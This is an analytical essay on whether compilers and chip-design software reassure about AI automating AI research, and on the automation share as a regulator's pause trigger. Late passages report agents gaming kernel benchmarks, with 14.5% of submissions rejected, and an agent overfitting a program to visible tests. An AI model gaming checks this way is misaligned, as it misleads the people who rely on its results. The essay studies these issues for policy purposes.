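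The claim that a high automation share is not sufficient for a research explosion still holds, but it can be proved only if the basket is stated. On the 1990 basket, with reuse included, chip design passed 90% automation in 1997 and 99% in 2007 without any acceleration.

Compilers are a weaker counterexample than people usually assume. They automated nearly all of the translation, but translation was three-quarters of the job in the example, so FORTRAN alone would not have triggered an alarm for a regulator who counted the whole job. The false alarms come from baskets of tasks that are narrow, such as translation by itself, or old, such as the chip design methods of 1990. A broad and recent basket would do better, but it goes out of date quickly when AI is changing the work, and each revision means deciding again what to count. For now, the AI companies make that decision themselves.

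## Where the comparison with AI research holds and where it fails

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, sees AI as a continuation of decades of automation. In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that programmers stopped writing assembly language because compilers write it for them. Type checkers, search engines and autocomplete each took over a little more of the work. AI agents are now doing the same, so he finds it hard to say where in this sequence AI begins.

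Patel remarked that compilers had made programmers more productive without leading to an explosion. But Karpathy thinks the explosion is already happening, and told him, "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time." Karpathy had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and found only the same steady growth of about 2% a year, and he expects AI to leave that rate unchanged too. However, steady growth has a constant doubling time, so it is not an explosion in the usual sense.

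In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Karpathy believed in an intelligence explosion yet expected growth to stay at 2% "like it's some law of nature". Karpathy had also described superintelligence as basically just automation, which Mowshowitz called "intelligence denialism" because a superintelligence could invent things that people cannot. Mowshowitz did not know how to answer someone who believes in an explosion but leaves feedback out of the model. This complaint is fair because Karpathy's evidence, like the chip trend that Yudkowsky distrusted, comes from a period when people did the research, so it can't show how strong the feedback will be when machines do it.

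Patel objected that change can look gradual from close up and still be an acceleration. His example was the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year, which cut the doubling time from about 350 years to 35. Yet nobody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would find one key invention that caused the rise. Karpathy was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution, but said he had no strong opinion.

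People cite the history of compilers and chip design software as evidence against using the automation share as a pause trigger, because the share came close to 100% without runaway progress. They also cite it as reassurance that AI research will go the same way. A difference between AI and the older tools can remove the reassurance without answering the objection to the trigger. But a regulator only needs a rule that works for AI, so a difference could also justify the trigger if it made a high share a stronger sign of runaway progress in AI research than it was in programming.

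### A tool that keeps taking on new work

The FORTRAN compiler never chose methods or looked for wrong formulas, so making it faster did not shorten the other 30 hours of the programmer's job.

AI models take on new work with each release. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Anthropic also says people can now give Claude a vaguely specified engineering problem, so they supply the goal but no longer the method. Parnas thought "automatic programming" was always a euphemism because people still had to describe the steps, but much of the time they no longer have to.

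Chip design offers the best reason to doubt that AI will go on to choose its own goals. Between 1972 and 2001, chip design software also moved upwards, from masks to placement to the choice of gates, but it never went on to decide what chips should do. Engineers still have to specify that. However, people wrote a separate program for each of those steps, over some thirty years, whereas a new Claude model usually gets better at many kinds of task at once. AI could still stall at choosing goals, which was Claude's weakest area in Anthropic's own measurements, though it was improving.

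This difference undermines only the reassurance. If anything, it makes the share a slightly better trigger. In 1957 one narrow program could take over 70% of a job, but if AI reaches 70% of a broad list of research tasks, it has probably done so through abilities that will help with the other 30%.

### Agents that write compilers and design chips

Compilers did not invent better compilers. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in usage fees. The 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could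 not compile any big real program.

It was a poor compiler. Even with all its optimisations on, the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison (2026) quotes. He thought its flaws were typical of AI systems, which were good at combining known techniques and reaching measurable targets but struggled with the open-ended generalisation that a production compiler needs.

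By September, agents were beating a production compiler on some programs. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) worked with kernels, here meaning small programs that each run one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Programmers often write these in Triton, a language whose compiler chooses and arranges the chip's instructions. Costa and colleagues bypassed that part of the compiler and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the low-level code directly. A test program checked each attempt for errors, timed it, and returned the results to the model for another try.

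On 22 kernels, the model's code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the compiler's. Simple kernels ran at about the same speed. The largest gains came from rearrangements the compiler does not perform, such as feeding packed one-bit numbers straight into the chip's matrix circuits. Compilers had always depended on people to notice such tricks and write them as rules.

Costa and colleagues also gave one matrix multiplication to a series of OpenAI models, with the same set-up and budget. GPT-5.4's code ran at 0.73 times the speed of the compiler's, GPT-5.5's at 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.97 and GPT-6 Astra's at 1.00, so general-purpose models had caught up with a specialised tool on this task. The models cost roughly $1 to $15 per kernel, far more than the compiler, which needs only milliseconds, but a company pays this once for a kernel that it may run billions of times.

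Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, did something similar at Amazon on a much larger scale. Over a thousand agents worked at once on 235 kernels from a benchmark made by the chip company NVIDIA. For each kernel, one agent read the record of everything tried so far, picked an earlier version to build on, and gave other agents a direction each to try. By 11 November the agents had a correct version of every kernel. On the 209 kernels with published results, the agents' versions were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions.

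Companies have also started to use AI agents to design chips. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) reports that an AI system from Architect Labs took under two weeks to produce an AI accelerator's RTL description, its verification material and the software to run it. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for prototypes. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes Frostbite, a processor that delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture, and 3.83 times on the 15 test programs without AI tuning.

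Faster kernels let the same chips run more AI, including more agents that write kernels. This is closer to self-improvement than GCC's three-stage build, in which the gain stops after one round because the compiler cannot find new optimisations. But the Amazon loop was not closed either, because one model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the work and was no better at it at the end than at the start. Any feedback has to go through the next model, which people still help to build.

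The gains also have a limit. NVIDIA's benchmark includes an estimate of how fast a perfect kernel would run on the same chip, which is about ten times the reference speed for the two largest groups of kernels. Amazon's agents had reached about four times the reference speed, leaving at most a further factor of two and a half to three. Between 73% and 85% of each group's gain came in the first 15% of the running time. Like compilers, agents that write kernels run out of inefficiency to remove unless somebody changes the chip or the calculation.

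The other reply is that agents depend on the older tools. Carlini's agents used GCC to find their own mistakes. The chip design agents that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell "all answer to older tools", according to Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, asks whether AI still needs compilers, and quotes the developers of the TVM compiler, who think it does. Without a shared compiler, they argue, agents would have to reinvent the same machinery every time they worked on a kernel. This dependence doesn't slow progress, however, because an agent that uses a compiler as a tool still does the part of the work that compiler writers used to do.

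So compilers and chip design software can't reassure anyone on this point, because neither case included a tool that improved tools of its own kind. The share of work automated is also a flawed measure, because it doesn't reflect this difference. If a company's researchers spend 2% of their hours on kernels and 2% on writing up meetings, AI that takes over either task raises the share by two points, but only the kernel work gives the company more computing power for research.

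### Nowhere else to go

When compilers took over translating programs into machine code, programmers moved to analysis and design, which no machine of the time could do. People who lose research tasks to AI may find that AI can also do the tasks they move to.

Amazon's kernel project shows how quickly this can happen. Running a thousand agents created new jobs, such as watching for and repairing faults in the prompts, tools and tests that the agents relied on. In an earlier decade these would have been new occupations for people, but Qu and colleagues gave them to other agents. The new work left for people was mostly approving the repairs and deciding which kernels to submit and which problems should get more agents.

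Karpathy replied that jobs are messier than lists of tasks suggest. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that computers would replace radiologists because computers are very good at recognising things in images, but the profession has grown. The job includes dealing with patients and much else that the prediction left out. AI research has fewer such parts because nearly all of it happens on computers.

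This difference undermines both the reassurance and any automated share calculated from a fixed list of tasks. That list leaves out people's new tasks, so only a yearly survey of what people do would show that AI had taken those over too.

### Workers that a company can copy

Patel's main argument against Karpathy was that AI able to do a researcher's whole job is "labor itself". A tool can never save its users more than all of the time they spent on a task. If a company has 1,000 researchers and a new tool halves the time their work takes, it gets as much done as 2,000 researchers would have without the tool. If it can instead run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, it has 101,000 researchers, and could add more with more chips.

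Karpathy answered that computers were labour too. People once did calculations for a living, machines took over the work, and growth stayed the same. The compiler is an even better example for his side, since copying it cost almost nothing and every computing centre had one. More copies did little to speed up progress because one was enough to translate all the programs a centre could write. Copying matters only if the copies have useful work to do, so this difference depends on AI's breadth.

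Even then, copies may get in one another's way more than people do. Carlini's 16 agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to fix. But when they tried to compile Linux, a single giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. At that stage, 16 agents were no better than one, so λ, the exponent in the growth equation for how much extra effort helps, was zero.

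Carlini solved the problem with a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to be in the selected files, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. This method was a person's idea, and it depended on a reliable compiler that people had already written. But Amazon's later system gave its agents separate directions automatically, so AI already has some of this skill at dividing up work.

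The share of work done by AI doesn't show a regulator how much faster research is going, because AI can be copied and the share doesn't measure the size of the workforce. When people work 10 hours on a project and AI does what would have taken people 90, the share is 90%. If the company then runs a thousand times as many copies of the same AI, the share measured in hours of work rises to 99.99%, although the AI is no more capable. The share measured on a fixed set of tasks stays at 90%, although the AI does a thousand times as much work.

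### The last person

If a job has 100 steps and a person must do one of them, that person limits how fast the whole job can go. Patel suggested that wages might therefore climb until AI does 99% of a job, then collapse when the last 1% is automated. Mowshowitz thought the wage might be low even at 99% if almost anybody could do the remaining step. They agree that this step is the bottleneck, so automating it could speed up the job more than automating the other 99 did.

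Compilers show on a small scale that taking the last person out of a task can change the work in kind. If a compiler had translated 99% of a program and left the rest to the programmer, the programmer would still have had to learn the machine's instructions and read through the output, and the accountants who learned COBOL in a few months could not have used it. Because compilers did the whole translation, people who knew no machine code could write programs. This did not cause runaway progress, because people were still doing everything else.

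Karpathy doubted that automation removes people from a job all at once. He expected call centres, for example, to give AI 80% of the calls, while employees handled the rest and each supervised perhaps five AIs. Even with driverless cars, he said, "we haven't actually removed the person", because remote staff help cars that get into difficulty. If this happens in research too, people will keep approving and choosing for years, and their pace will still matter.

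But companies can drop an approval step at any time, and competition gives them a reason to. In the final run of Amazon's kernel search, no person approved individual kernels until it was time to submit them.

No compiler or chip design program ever removed the last person from the whole job, so their history gives no reassurance about what would happen if AI research did. The share of work automated is also a poor measure of that step, because it would rise by only one point, from 99% to 100%, at what may be the biggest change of all. A regulator might therefore want a trigger well before 100%. A pause at 90% might turn out to be unnecessary, but proof that the last step matters would come only after it had happened.

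### Decades of warning

Individual computing centres took up FORTRAN quickly, but the whole transition was slow. About 15 years passed between the first compilers and "analyst" becoming a common job title. Chip design software took more than three decades to go from placing parts to doing most of the detailed work. People had time to retrain and to build tools for checking the software's output.

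The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads went from under 1% to 26% in about seven months. If machines take over half of the remaining work at regular intervals, going from 90% to 99% automation takes about 3.3 intervals. A government would have 33 years between the two thresholds if each interval lasted ten years, as in the steady-growth example, but only 20 months if each lasted six months.

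Checking tools already lag behind the code that agents can write. Costa and colleagues tried accepting only kernels that a program could prove equivalent to the original. The proof program did not cover the newest chip instructions, so the agents had to avoid them, and their matrix multiplication fell from 1.03 times the compiler's speed to 0.24 times. Extending the proof program to cover most of the kernels added 18,000 lines to the 42,000 that users have to take on trust.

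Karpathy replied that demonstrations always come long before practical use. A truck drove itself in a demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, and in 2025 he still did not consider self-driving finished. Mowshowitz emphasized instead how fast Waymo was growing, from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, though that is still far too few to affect GDP. He added that a gradual transition leads to the same outcome as a sudden one, and that the ten years Karpathy expected it to take is not long.

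Slow adoption also delays automation less in AI research than in the rest of the economy. A company that builds a research tool can start using it without waiting for anyone else, whereas a self-driving car needs permits, passengers and maintenance depots.

The speed of the change undermines the reassurance, but the automated share is still a useful measure. The speed is a reason to set any trigger lower and to measure more often, since the share could pass through the whole dangerous range between a regulator's annual reports.

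### What still carries over

Anthropic says the trend points to an AI system that builds its own successor "given enough compute", which is a large condition. Karpathy halved the error rate of Yann LeCun's 1989 program for recognising handwritten digits by using algorithms from 33 years later. To do better, he had to add ten times as much training data and train for much longer. He concluded that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together, in AI as in computing generally. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that a company can make up for a weakness in one of these by putting much more into the others.

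In Forethought's model, 900 times as much labour raises research input 30-fold, but it would add nothing if researchers and experiments were needed in fixed proportions. The kernel projects suggest that the real effect is in between, because agents that write faster kernels free up computing power for more experiments. If fixed proportions hold and better kernels cut the chip time for every experiment to a tenth, roughly the limit for the basic operations in NVIDIA's benchmark, research input would rise tenfold, a third of the increase in Forethought's model. The gain would be smaller at a leading AI company, whose kernels are probably already better than the reference versions.

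Experiments need careful measurement as well as chips. Qu and colleagues concluded that the number of reliable measurements per hour, not the number of agents, limited how far their search could grow. Repairing one fault in the testing system let the agents evaluate 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. Costa and colleagues timed their kernels one at a time on otherwise idle chips, because anything else running on a chip would distort the result.

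Human review has not sped up much either. Half of Amazon's kernels were longer than about 7,000 lines. If all 235 were that long, a reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need almost three working years to get through them. Skipping the review is risky because a faulty kernel usually returns plausible but wrong numbers instead of crashing. Agents also find ways to score well without doing the work. When NVIDIA's researchers ran agents on the benchmark, they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for doing this. Amazon relied on automatic checks and added new ones whenever the search found a way around them. Unlike human review, such checks can grow with the number of agents, but somebody has to notice each new trick before adding a check for it.

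As with compilers, making the work easier leads to more of it. Luu writes in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* that making programs faster once required rare skills and now takes a few typed sentences, so optimisations that used to make sense only for the largest projects are now worthwhile for smaller ones. An agent spent a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns. At first it tuned the program so closely to one set of tests that the program did badly on others, and the results improved only after users warned the agent that they were holding back a second set. Much of this new work will make ordinary software faster and contribute nothing to AI research, just as the payroll programs of the 1960s contributed nothing to computing.

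Some skills also need practice in the world. At Tesla, Karpathy came to think of reliability as a "march of nines". Getting a system to work 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and each takes about as much work as the one before. Tesla managed two or three in his five years there. At two years per nine, a system that works 90% of the time needs eight more years to reach 99.999%, even though it already looks nearly finished on a chart of success rates. Patel replied that today's models already have much of what Tesla had to build, such as the ability to make sense of an unfamiliar scene. Karpathy was not sure how much of it they have.

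How reliable automated research needs to be depends on how much a failure sets the work back. An agent can try a thousand kernels and get hundreds wrong, because a test catches the bad ones within minutes. A chip company finds out whether its design works only when the factory sends back the first chips, and Redwood and Frostbite had not reached that stage when their makers announced them. Training a leading AI model is closer to making a chip than to testing a kernel. It takes a large part of a company's computing power, and some faults appear only at full size. If there are only a few such runs a year, even a thousand agents can't gain experience with them any faster.
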